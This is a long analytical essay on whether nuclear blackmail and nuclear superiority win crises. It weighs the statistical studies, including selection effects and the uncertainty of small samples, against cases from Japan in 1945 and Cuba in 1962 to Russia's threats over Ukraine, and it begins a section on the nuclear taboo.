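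A more basic problem is that the side with more warheads nearly always had stronger conventional forces too. The only two exceptions among the 52 entries came from the crises over Angola and Afghanistan in the 1970s. With so little variation, no statistical method can reliably separate the effect of warheads on who won from the effect of conventional forces.

Higgins and colleagues did find that states with a second-strike force were more likely to win, and this held under most of the alternatives they tried. The finding fits Glaser's view that being able to retaliate at all is what counts. But it comes from the same few crises, and they warned against drawing strong conclusions from it.

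Another objection is that Kroenig's measure treats a lead of one warhead like a lead of ten thousand. In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin (2023) asked how large a lead has to be before it matters. Using crisis data up to 2010, they tested every possible threshold, each time leaving out the crises in which the gap between the two arsenals was smaller than the threshold. Sukin described the results in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023).

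| Smallest lead that counts as superiority | How the superior side did |
|---|---|
| One more warhead | Better than the inferior side |
| Twice as many warheads | No better |
| 18 times as many | The weaker side deterred it 82% of the time |
| 50 times as many | It always failed, with one arguable exception |

Nuclear superiority was therefore associated with victory only when the arsenals were similar, where a lead matters least. The pattern held under six ways of recording the outcomes. But few crises were very lopsided, so the bottom rows of the table depend on a handful of cases. The pattern also does not mean that a state could win more crises by scrapping its warheads. Fanlo and Sukin's explanation is that small nuclear states enter crises with much larger ones only when they have a great deal to lose by backing down. When giving in is safe, they do so early, and no crisis occurs.

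### Disputes that never become crises

Fanlo and Sukin's explanation involves a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases we observe are not a random sample of those that could have occurred. Such effects could hide a real benefit of nuclear weapons. Suppose two challengers, one with nuclear weapons and one without, each have 100 disputes with other states.

| | Nuclear challenger | Non-nuclear challenger |
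|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Target gives in before any threat | 60 | 25 |
| Challenger makes a threat | 40 | 75 |
| Threat succeeds | 8 (20% of threats) | 24 (32% of threats) |
| Target gives in, with or without a threat | 68 | 49 |

These invented numbers reproduce the success rates in *Standoffs*, but in this example nuclear weapons are a large advantage. Timid targets yield to the nuclear challenger without being asked, so it threatens only stubborn ones. A researcher with a list of threats would see just the fourth row of the table and conclude that nuclear weapons don't help.

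Sechser and Fuhrmann checked in several ways for selection effects, such as nuclear states picking harder fights. Governments rarely give up territory or their own leadership willingly, but these were the subject of only 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands. Nuclear challengers also had no consistent advantage when Sechser and Fuhrmann analysed high-stakes and low-stakes disputes separately. A model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works gave similar results.

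These checks make it unlikely that nuclear states fail simply because they ask for more. Silent concessions are harder to rule out because nobody has a list of them, but Downes and Glaser doubt there are many. A target that fears a nuclear threat has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come and the target can usually still give in if it does. Any concession big enough to justify a nuclear threat would also be conspicuous, and Downes and Glaser know of no example.

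Anderson, Debs and Monteiro argued in 2019 that merely acquiring nuclear weapons can bring concessions, and they offered four cases. But Downes and Glaser point out that three of these involve concessions from allies. The fourth is the American decision to recognise the People's Republic of China, which has other explanations, such as the wish to isolate the Soviet Union.

Selection also bears on Kroenig's complaint that strength does not predict success in the threat data. Weight matters a great deal in boxing, but it is little help in predicting who will win a title fight, because organisers match boxers by weight. Something similar happens in international disputes. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, governments consider each other's visible strength and interests before they start or continue a crisis, and those that are badly outmatched drop out. The remaining opponents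 are fairly evenly matched overall, since the side with the weaker army usually has a stronger interest in the dispute. Strength then no longer predicts who wins, even though it helped determine which governments entered the crisis and stayed in it.

The same reasoning weakens the case against the usefulness of nuclear weapons. If governments have already taken an arsenal into account before a threat is made, a list of threats may show no link between arsenals and outcomes even though the weapons had an effect earlier. *Standoffs* is strong evidence that a nuclear state's spoken demands are not especially likely to succeed, but weaker evidence about what governments do to avoid such demands.

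### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser's solution was to count nuclear compellent threats rather than demands by nuclear states. A threat qualified if a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened to use nuclear weapons if the target refused. The threat could be tacit, such as a nuclear alert. They found only ten such threats since 1945, in nine cases.

| Year | Threatening state | Target | Demand | Could the target foresee a nuclear threat? | Plausible success? |
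|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | No | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal area | No | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | Yes | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | Yes | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Partly | Yes |
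| June 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Yes | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Yes | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Yes | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No | No |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | Yes | No |

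Two of the ten barely qualify. Nixon's alert over Vietnam was so badly designed that the Soviet government could not tell what he wanted, and the warning to Egypt in 1973 was extremely vague.

Downes and Glaser left out many episodes that other writers treat as nuclear blackmail. Some of these involved deterrent threats, like the American ones over Taiwan in the 1950s. Others involved a demand but no nuclear threat. President Eisenhower, for instance, later said that nuclear threats had brought China to terms in the Korean War, but Downes and Glaser concluded that none of the ways he was supposed to have conveyed them stands up to scrutiny. By their definition, a nuclear compellent threat occurred in about 6 per cent of Beardsley and Asal's pairs and 17 per cent of Kroenig's.

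Downes and Glaser's third kind of evidence is timing. A target that can foresee a nuclear threat can concede early or avoid the dispute. If it carries on, it is probably committed, and it has already considered the other side's arsenal. Downes and Glaser expect some of these threats to work and others to fail, depending on what each side does during the crisis to show how much it cares. In their account, China ignored Soviet bombing exercises in June 1969 because Mao Zedong thought the border meant little to the Soviet Union. He took the danger seriously in August, after Soviet diplomats had asked other governments how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites.

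A surprise is different because the target could not take the nuclear threat into account beforehand. Japan's leaders did not know that the atomic bomb existed when they decided to keep fighting in 1945. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev expected to finish installing his missiles in Cuba before anyone noticed. In such cases the nuclear balance should matter more, and a state with a large advantage should be more likely to succeed.

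The theory is sensible, but ten threats are too few to test it well. Two of the four surprises succeeded, compared with one of the six threats that targets could foresee. The Cuban crisis, counted here as a surprise, had features of both kinds. Counting it as foreseeable would leave one success in three surprises and two in seven foreseeable threats. Downes and Glaser also developed the theory with these cases in view, so the cases illustrate it but are weak evidence for it. The finished article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, appeared in *Security Studies* in 2026 and centres on the same distinction.

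Even the three successes are open to argument. The Soviet Union invaded Manchuria in the same week as the atomic bombings, and historians still disagree about which did more to make Japan surrender. Kennedy also made concessions over Cuba. China returned to the border talks in 1969 but then refused to make concessions, so Sechser and Fuhrmann call the Soviet success "feeble". Downes and Glaser reply that the Soviet Union had demanded only that China talk.

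The two lists of successes overlap very little, though both include Cuba. *Standoffs* omits Japan because the United States and Japan were already at war, and it records the Soviet demand for talks in 1969 as a failure because China complied only after some fighting. It counts the Soviet demands over Suez as two successes, but Downes and Glaser think Britain and France withdrew because of American economic pressure. Without Suez, the success rate of nuclear-armed challengers in *Standoffs* would fall from 20 to about 16 per cent.

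### How much so few cases can show

Suppose that every threat of a given kind has the same chance of success, like tosses of a weighted coin. Ten successes in 49 threats would then suggest a chance of about 20 per cent, but a somewhat higher or lower chance could easily have produced the same result. The Wilson formula gives a range of plausible values. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of threats, the 95 per cent range is:

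(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The range shrinks as n grows, and it is very wide when n is ten.

| Kind of threat | Successes | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any compellent threat by a nuclear-armed state | 10 of 49 | 20% | 11–34% |
| The same, counting each episode once | 7 of 39 | 18% | 9–33% |
| Any compellent threat by a non-nuclear state | about 62 of 193 | 32% | 26–39% |
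| Nuclear compellent threats | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |

*Standoffs* gives the number as 49 in its text, but its lists of successes and failures add up to 51, and Downes and Glaser count 50. These differences barely change the rate. A bigger problem is that joint threats are not independent of each other, so the second row counts episodes.

The ranges for nuclear and non-nuclear challengers overlap, so these figures do not establish that nuclear weapons make demands less effective, but they are much harder to reconcile with a large benefit. If nuclear weapons had doubled the success rate of ordinary threats, to about 64 per cent, a result as low as ten successes in 49 would be almost impossible. The claim that owning nuclear weapons generally helps a state get what it demands is therefore plausible only if very many concessions have gone unrecorded.

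The evidence on nuclear threats is much less certain. Their true success rate could be anywhere from a third of the rate for ordinary threats to nearly twice that rate. It also depends on which cases historians count as successes. Counting only the Soviet threat of August 1969 gives one success in ten, while adding Suez to Downes and Glaser's three gives four. Sechser and Fuhrmann's statement that nuclear blackmail "does not work" is too strong for this evidence, and their own account of Cuba and the Chinese border is more cautious. Kroenig's claim that nuclear superiority wins crises is also too strong, because he had few independent cases and warhead numbers were closely correlated with conventional strength.

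Treating crises like coin flips is also a generous assumption. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* objects to counting nuclear crises as interchangeable data points, because personalities, miscalculations and accidents decided how they ended. If that is right, even the wide ranges in the table are too narrow, because they allow for luck but not for the possibility that the next crisis will be unlike any before it.

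## Attempts at nuclear blackmail from 1945 to Ukraine

The argument over whether nuclear blackmail works depends largely on three disputed successes: Japan in 1945, Cuba in 1962 and the Sino-Soviet border in 1969. Each time, the target did something the threatening government wanted, but the nuclear threat may not have been the reason.

In his 2018 book, Kroenig argued that the side with the superior nuclear arsenal tends to get its way, citing the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the American nuclear alert of 1973 and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. Christopher Preble and Lucas Ruiz examined the same four cases for the Stimson Center in April 2026, using transcripts, letters and intelligence papers. They concluded that superior powers could frighten their opponents but not compel them. The dispute bears on what nuclear force the United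 States should build. In 2023 a congressional commission of twelve experts, including Kroenig, concluded that the country needs a force that is larger, differently composed, or both, to face Russia and China together.

### Japan, 1945

On 26 July 1945 the Allies called on Japan to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction". They did not mention an atomic bomb, and Japanese leaders could reasonably have expected more firebombing. President Truman made the nuclear threat only after an American aircraft had destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast. He warned of "a rain of ruin from the air" if Japan still refused. On 9 August a second bomb killed another 35,000 people in Nagasaki. Japan accepted the Allied terms on 15 August.

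Few threats have been easier to believe than the American nuclear threat against Japan in 1945. According to the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, whom Downes and Glaser cite, most of the Japanese cabinet knew by the day after Hiroshima that many more cities might be destroyed in the same way. The usual reasons for doubting a nuclear threat didn't apply, because the United States was already fighting an all-out war and expected heavy losses if it had to invade, Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and there was not yet a taboo on using them.

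Although Japan's leaders believed the threat, the cabinet stayed divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. The ministers followed him out of deference, as he had no authority to make them. On the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the Soviet Union had also invaded Manchuria, which ended Japan's hope that Moscow would help it negotiate better terms. Downes and Glaser conclude that the bombings still played at least a significant part in the emperor's decision. That judgement is reasonable, but Japan is a poor guide to later crises because the United States had already carried out its threat, against a country it was close to defeating anyway.

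### Korea, Suez and Berlin

In November 1950 Truman said that the United States was considering using nuclear weapons in Korea, but he attached no demand to the remark and quickly took it back. Eisenhower later claimed to have made nuclear threats in the spring of 1953 to get China to accept the American armistice terms, but the records contain no convincing evidence of them. A simpler explanation for the armistice is that Stalin died in March 1953 and his successors wanted the war over.

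The Soviet threat over Suez was much clearer, though it was a bluff. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in late October 1956, after President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. The Soviet government was busy crushing the uprising in Hungary and did not intervene at first. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to London and Paris demanding an end to the offensive. He asked the British what position they would be in if stronger states attacked them with modern destructive weapons, such as rockets. His letter to Israel made the same demand without the nuclear threat.

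The Soviet Union could not have hit any of these countries with nuclear weapons, and it had far less at stake than they did. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, does not seem to have been very worried. Historians who have seen Soviet records confirm that the threat was empty, and nearly all scholars credit American economic pressure for the decision to stop. Khrushchev's government could still point out that the fighting ended soon after it sent the letters.

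In 1958, and again in 1961, Khrushchev demanded that American, British and French forces leave West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. His spoken nuclear threats were deterrent, because he threatened to retaliate only if the West used nuclear weapons first. But he also backed his demands with nuclear tests and deployments. The Soviet Union carried out over twenty tests in the autumn of 1958 and stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany, then carried out about fifty more tests in the autumn of 1961. Downes and Glaser count both episodes as compellence because Khrushchev was trying to change the status quo by creating a situation in which the West could hold the city only by escalating.

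Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin, extended them and finally dropped them. He also held back from signing a separate treaty with East Germany. That treaty would have left the Western powers to force their way through to the city if the East Germans closed the roads. American officials concluded that he was not serious and stood firm. Some writers have called Berlin a Soviet success because West Germany went on to forgo nuclear weapons, but the most authoritative accounts give that reading little support.

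### Cuba, 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded that it remove them. His spoken nuclear threat was meant to deter an attack. He promised full retaliation if anyone launched a missile from the island. He made the threat meant to compel the missiles' removal tacitly, as the navy blockaded Cuba, the army prepared to invade, and American forces raised their alert level during the speech and again two nights later, to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level.

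Khrushchev was defiant at first. By the morning of 25 October, however, he had decided that keeping the missiles in Cuba would mean a war, which he expected to become nuclear. He resolved to remove them if the United States promised not to invade. News of DEFCON 2 reached Moscow too late to influence this decision, so Downes and Glaser attribute it mostly to the invasion he thought was coming. His terms then changed with how soon he expected the invasion. After hearing of the alert, he sent a letter asking only for the promise not to invade. When no attack followed, he sent a second letter asking the United States to withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey as well.

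Kennedy liked the idea. The Jupiters were obsolete, and his government had already considered removing them. On 27 October he told his advisers that to any rational man "it will look like a very fair trade". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, objected that allies would stop trusting American protection if Washington appeared to trade away Turkey's defence for its own safety. Kennedy therefore kept the trade secret. He sent his brother Robert to offer it to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, while in public the United States promised only not to invade Cuba.

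Kennedy hid the deal even from his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, who later ran American foreign policy believing that standing firm had been enough. The public did not learn about it for decades. Bundy eventually admitted, "We misled our colleagues, our countrymen, our successors, and our allies."

Kroenig's case for superiority relies partly on what participants said. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, attended some of the crisis meetings and thought that American "nuclear preponderance" had made the Russians back off. Six other members of the administration, including Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, denied this in a 1982 essay for *Time*. Kroenig discounts their account because they were Democrats trying to discredit Ronald Reagan's arms build-up.

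In the Stimson Center report, Preble and Ruiz answer by quoting Kennedy, often from recordings he made without telling his advisers. "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway," he said of the Soviet Union on 16 October. After the crisis he told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been a substantial deterrent to him. The Americans thought there were about two dozen of them, while the whole Soviet stockpile held some 3,350 warheads. The danger on the island was greater than Kennedy knew, because Soviet forces there had 158 nuclear warheads, 95 to 100 of them ready for use. About 80 of the 158 were for cruise missiles that would have been useful only against an invasion.

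This is strong evidence that superiority gave Kennedy little comfort, and it helps explain why he made concessions to reach a settlement. It is weaker evidence about Khrushchev, who could have feared the larger American arsenal even if it didn't reassure Kennedy. But Khrushchev had another good reason to give way, which complicates Kroenig's argument. The United States could overwhelm Soviet forces in the Caribbean without using nuclear weapons. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, made this point in *The Logic of Nuclear Superiority* (2018), and thought it hard to be sure whether the nuclear or the local conventional advantage had mattered more.

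Preble and Ruiz also suggest that the Soviet scheme might have collapsed on its own. Documents that Russia declassified in 2022 describe a disorganised operation with missing maps, no interpreters, and camouflage nets in the colours of a Russian forest. Soviet officers who scouted the island saw at once that its thin palm trees would not hide missiles, but nobody told Khrushchev. This explains how the Americans found the missiles, but not why Khrushchev removed them.

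Luck may have helped prevent war during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Its captain thought that war had begun and, in the usual account, ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on board and refused to consent. Brinkmanship depends on the risk of unintended war, and that risk seems to have been real that day. Kennedy compelled the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba, but he did so by raising a risk that also threatened the United States, and he had to make concessions to end the crisis.

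### The Chinese border, 1969

The Soviet Union made its threats in 1969 after China attacked it. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River, and killed 31 of them. After a second battle on 15 March, Mao Zedong ordered his forces to stop. He seems to have wanted only to discourage Soviet provocations along the border, but Soviet leaders feared a much larger invasion. They made their first nuclear threats, in a military newspaper and in Mandarin radio broadcasts, to deter it.

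The threats became compellent when the Soviet government tried to bring China back to border talks that Beijing had refused to resume. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. Mao ignored the exercises, and in July rejected a proposal for a high-level meeting.

In August the Soviet Union tried again. Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover in Washington, asked a State Department analyst over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet diplomats put similar questions to other governments and communist parties. On 27 August CIA director Richard Helms told reporters about these enquiries.

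That same day the Chinese Communist Party put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of a group to evacuate people and industry from the big cities, and it told city residents to dig shelters. On 28 August it mobilised the border provinces. Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September and warned him that China would treat an attack on its nuclear facilities as war and fight to the end. China tested two nuclear devices later that month. On 7 October it agreed to talks and dropped its condition that Moscow first admit the existing border came from "unequal treaties".

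Chinese leaders still feared a Soviet attack after the dispute about holding talks had ended. Mao and others left Beijing in mid-October, partly because they suspected that the Soviet negotiators' aircraft might be carrying nuclear weapons. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The talks opened two days later and dragged on without result. The two countries did not settle the border until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

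Kroenig calls this "a rare case of successful nuclear compellence". Preble and Ruiz reply that the Soviet Union gained no territory, punished nobody and got nothing of substance in the negotiations. They are right about that, but they go too far when they add that the Soviet Union did not compel China to do anything China was not already inclined to do. By their own account, China had been resisting talks, and talks were all the Soviet Union had demanded.

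A rival explanation is that China wanted better relations with the United States. Hyun-Binn Cho, a political scientist, argues that Chinese officials thought border talks with Moscow would make the United States more interested in improving relations, and that a message from President Nixon, which Romanian diplomats passed on, confirmed this view. Downes and Glaser object that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle, and that the Chinese notes of the meeting with the Romanians do not mention Nixon's message. The timing of the evacuation orders also fits fear of attack better than a plan to improve relations with the United States.

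Mao's growing belief that the Soviet Union might really attack explains China's agreement to talk better than Soviet nuclear superiority does. The Soviet Union already had an overwhelming nuclear advantage in March, when China attacked, and in June, when Mao ignored the bombers, and its advantage was no greater in August. Much of the change in Mao's belief came from an American official talking to the press. The concession was also small. China gave up some pride but no land by talking, so even a modest chance of attack could make it worthwhile. Soviet officers had doubts about forcing a larger concession. Nikolai Ogarkov, later chief of the general staff, argued that a few nuclear weapons could hardly annihilate a country of China's size, and that the Chinese would fight on relentlessly.

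### The alerts of October 1969 and October 1973

China's alert began five days into an unrelated American one. Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam into a peace settlement. He had written privately to the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, threatening "measures of great consequence and force" unless there was a breakthrough by 1 November. Ho rebuffed him. From 13 to 30 October the United States raised the readiness of its strategic bombers, stopped combat training flights and flew nuclear-armed B-52s in circles over the polar ice.

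Nixon wanted the Soviet government to notice the alert but the American public to miss it. He therefore kept the measures so modest that they looked like a bluff, and nothing clearly connected them to Vietnam. Nixon and Kissinger apparently never considered that Soviet leaders, who were in a crisis with China at the time, might take the alert as a warning about that crisis instead.

The United States made two separate threats during the 1973 alert. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel in early October, and by the last week of the month Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army. President Sadat asked for American and Soviet troops to enforce a ceasefire. The United States feared that the Soviet Union would send forces alone, so it raised its alert level to DEFCON 3 to deter this. Nixon also sent Sadat a note asking him to consider what would happen to Egypt if the two great nuclear powers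 confronted each other on its soil.

The Soviet Union did not send troops, and Sadat dropped his request. Kroenig credits the Soviet decision to the United States having nearly twice as many warheads and more accurate and reliable missiles. He adds that Washington persuaded Israel to observe the ceasefire. Preble and Ruiz think the Soviet leaders were never going to risk a war with the United States over Egypt and Syria. They also note that the alert was based partly on an intelligence report, probably wrong, that Soviet nuclear weapons were on their way to Egypt.

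Their argument from the Brezhnev Doctrine, which claimed a right for Moscow to intervene in socialist countries, is less convincing. Egypt lay outside its scope, but the doctrine did not rule out other interventions. Even so, Kroenig's reading gives little support to the idea of nuclear blackmail. If the alert worked on the Soviet Union, it worked as deterrence. Nobody made a nuclear threat against Israel, and the only compellent threat was the vague note to Sadat. According to a second-hand account by Victor Israelyan, a Soviet official, Sadat dismissed the American alert as "cheap blackmail".

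### Kargil and the argument over superiority

In 1999 Pakistani forces crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights above the town of Kargil. India drove them back with infantry, artillery and aircraft, and the United States pressed Pakistan to withdraw. Kroenig concludes that the superior nuclear power won, but he bases India's superiority on estimates of how many warheads each country could have made from its fissile material. Krepon points out that some of the best-informed analysts in India suspected that Pakistan was ahead.

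Preble and Ruiz also object that Kroenig distrusts Kennedy's officials because they had political motives, yet accepts the recollections of two senior Indian officials, George Fernandes and Brajesh Mishra. Historians cannot check those recollections against Indian archives, which are still closed. V. P. Malik, who commanded the Indian army, remembered Kargil as a limited war that India had to fight carefully because both it and Pakistan had nuclear weapons. Any nuclear signals the two countries exchanged were deterrent.

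India came closer to nuclear compellence two years later. After a terrorist attack on its parliament in December 2001, it demanded that Pakistan stop supporting militants who crossed the border and hand over twenty wanted men. It sent 800,000 troops to the frontier, moved nuclear-capable missiles into Punjab and tested another. But Indian officials said they would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a Pakistani nuclear attack, and the army stayed at the border for months without crossing it. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, made some superficial concessions and soon went back on them.

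Across these cases, Preble and Ruiz considerably weaken the claim that a larger arsenal wins crises. At Kargil nobody knew whose arsenal was larger. In 1969 the Soviet Union's huge advantage over China stayed constant, yet its threats failed at first and later succeeded. In 1962 Kennedy had the larger arsenal but didn't feel that he had an advantage. However, Preble and Ruiz object to general laws about crises and then propose one of their own, that superior powers "could not compel" their adversaries. Cuba and the Chinese border are both partial exceptions. In each case fear of nuclear war helped make the target give way, although the size of the arsenals doesn't explain when it did.

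American governments badly wanted nuclear superiority, even though it seems to bring little. Alexandre Debs, a political scientist whose work Preble and Ruiz cite, has a plausible explanation. Nobody can easily tell which nuclear policies work, so officials stick to the one that other people regard as competent, which for most of the Cold War was maintaining superiority.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

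Russia has directed most of its nuclear threats since February 2022 at the countries helping Ukraine. Perkovich (2026) cites a Voice of America count of 135 threats up to December 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, Russia wanted to deter NATO from joining the war and to limit the quantity, quality and use of Western weapons. CSIS's *The Long Shadow* found that the threats tended to intensify when the war went badly for Russia.

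NATO has not joined the war in Ukraine. Russia's nuclear arsenal was very probably a large part of the reason, but Russian officials' speeches about nuclear weapons may have added little. Western leaders would have known without them that a war with Russia could become nuclear, and they also had ordinary reasons to avoid a major war.

Russia's nuclear threats slowed Western arms deliveries to Ukraine, but only temporarily. Early in the war, governments argued at length about air defences and long-range weapons, and fear of escalation seems to have delayed their decisions. *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), by the Estonian research centre ICDS, describes how that fear later faded and governments gradually sent more. Desyatnikov's *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (2026) argues that the threats constrained President Biden's aid to Ukraine but had backfired by late October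 2025, when they failed to intimidate President Trump. William Schneider of the Hudson Institute is gloomier, arguing that American caution has taught friends and enemies alike that nuclear threats can deter Washington. Both may be right, because a threat that delays a weapon by a year can matter a great deal on the battlefield even if the weapon eventually arrives. It is hard to say how much of the delay the threats caused, because governments also worried about their own stocks and the time needed for training.

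The most dangerous moment came in September and October 2022, when about 20,000 Russian soldiers risked being trapped on the west bank of the Dnipro, near Kherson. Perkovich writes that concern about nuclear war rose to its highest level since the Cuban crisis. According to NSD's *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, he judged this the only urgent Russian threat of the war. Rob Bauer, the Dutch admiral who chaired NATO's Military Committee in 2022, told Euromaidan Press (*US warned Russia it would “be very, very sorry”*, 2026) that the Kremlin telephoned Paris, London and Washington to warn that it might use nuclear weapons. He said the United States answered that it would respond by destroying the Russian forces in Ukraine with conventional weapons.

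Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, and it failed to hold the city of Kherson. President Putin had declared the surrounding region part of Russia at the end of September and promised to defend it by all available means, but in November the Russian army withdrew across the river and Ukrainian troops entered the city. Bauer's account suggests that the American threat deterred Russia and that Russia gained very little from its own threat. However, he was defending NATO's record, and nobody outside the Kremlin knows how close Putin came to using a nuclear weapon.

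Russia's nuclear threats over attacks on its territory were at first deterrent. Once Ukrainian drones and missiles were hitting Russia regularly, the same threats became compellent, because they now demanded that the attacks stop. In November 2024 Russia widened its official grounds for nuclear use to include a conventional attack that threatens the territory of Russia or Belarus, and a massed launch of drones and missiles across the Russian border. The attacks continued, and PRIO's *Surge in nuclear brinksmanship cannot regain Russia’s position of strength* describes how Ukraine kept striking at Moscow after one series of nuclear displays. By August 2026 Ukrainian forces appeared to be waging a concerted campaign to destroy Russia's air defences (Ha, 2026, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 24, 2026*).

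Displays of missiles have been no more effective. Russia has fired the 9M729, a cruise missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, at targets in Ukraine, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Around the Victory Day parade in May 2026, Putin announced a successful test of the Sarmat, a very large intercontinental missile. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought he was covering up the embarrassment of having had to ask Ukraine not to attack the parade, according to UNN's *Putin's nuclear blackmail is designed to hide Russia's inability to protect Moscow*.

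In mid-November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, signed a declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. The following week Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike, but that Russia had not yet seen a "direct necessity" for one (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). According to a Ukrainian news report, *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War judged that he wanted Western governments to restrain Ukraine's attacks. But if Ukraine has already crossed Russia's line and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, the next warning is harder to believe.

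Nuclear threats have therefore not made Ukraine surrender, give up the land that Russia claims or stop its attacks. Russia still relies on conventional weapons to pursue those aims. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern 2026) reported that Russia was stepping up its bombardment of Kyiv, with three daytime strikes in a row. The war has not shown that nuclear compellence can never succeed, however, and Russia could make a threat far more frightening than an article by Medvedev. Downes and Glaser warned in January 2024 that if Russia were losing, a threat backed by visible preparations for a launch might extract at least limited concessions from Ukraine.

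| Episode | Demand | Form of threat | Outcome | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | Compel: surrender | Public warning after Hiroshima | Japan surrendered | Soviet entry into the war |
| Korea, 1953 | Compel: accept armistice terms | Claimed later, with no convincing evidence | China signed | Stalin's death; cost of the war |
| Suez, 1956 | Compel: halt the attack on Egypt | Letters mentioning rockets | Britain and France stopped | American economic pressure |
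| Berlin, 1958–61 | Compel: leave West Berlin | Nuclear tests; missiles in East Germany | Western forces stayed | None needed |
| Cuba, 1962 | Compel: remove the missiles | Alert and preparations to invade | Missiles removed, in a trade | Local conventional strength; American concessions |
| China, 1969 | Compel: resume border talks | Practice bombing; enquiries about a strike | Talks, but no settlement | China's wish for better relations with Washington |
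| Vietnam, October 1969 | Compel: help end the war | Secret bomber alert | No help | None needed |
| Soviet Union, 1973 | Deter: send no troops to Egypt | Worldwide alert | No troops sent | Moscow never meant to risk war |
| Egypt, 1973 | Compel: drop the request for troops | Vague note to Sadat | Request dropped | Dropping it cost Egypt little |
| Kargil, 1999 | Deter: keep the war limited | Nuclear signals on both sides | War stayed limited; Pakistan withdrew | Indian conventional force; American pressure |
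| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | Compel: end support for militants | Missile movements and a test | Brief, superficial concessions | Mass mobilisation; foreign pressure |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Deter: keep NATO out | Speeches, exercises, changes of doctrine | NATO stayed out | The arsenal itself; general wish to avoid war |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Deter: limit Western weapons | Repeated warnings about red lines | Deliveries slowed, then grew | Limited stocks; time for training |
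| Ukraine, since 2022 | Compel: stop attacks on Russia | Wider doctrine; Medvedev's warnings | Attacks continued | None needed |

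## The nuclear taboo and what it does to threats

In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina had none, but Britain retook the islands with ships, aircraft and infantry. The Argentine government had evidently not expected a nuclear attack. States may discount this danger partly because of the nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself and not only imprudent.

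### A belief about use, not a habit of non-use

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who has done more than anyone to develop the idea, defined the taboo in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that first use is prohibited, and the decades without nuclear use are at most one of its effects. Someone who has never eaten dog may never have been offered any. They have a taboo against it only if they would refuse it even if it were free and well cooked.

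The taboo covers every nuclear weapon, including tactical ones, which are meant for the battlefield and can do less damage than a heavy conventional raid. It is an unusual taboo because governments own nuclear weapons and openly prepare to use them. The law is also incomplete. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. A treaty in force since 2021 bans the weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

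Leaders might hold back for several other reasons, and each leaves something unexplained.

| Explanation | Why a leader holds back | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Nobody has done it for a long time | How the habit began |
| Fear of retaliation | The enemy or its ally would strike back | Restraint against enemies that could not |
| Military unsuitability | The weapon would not do the job, or another would do it better | Restraint when officers thought it would work |
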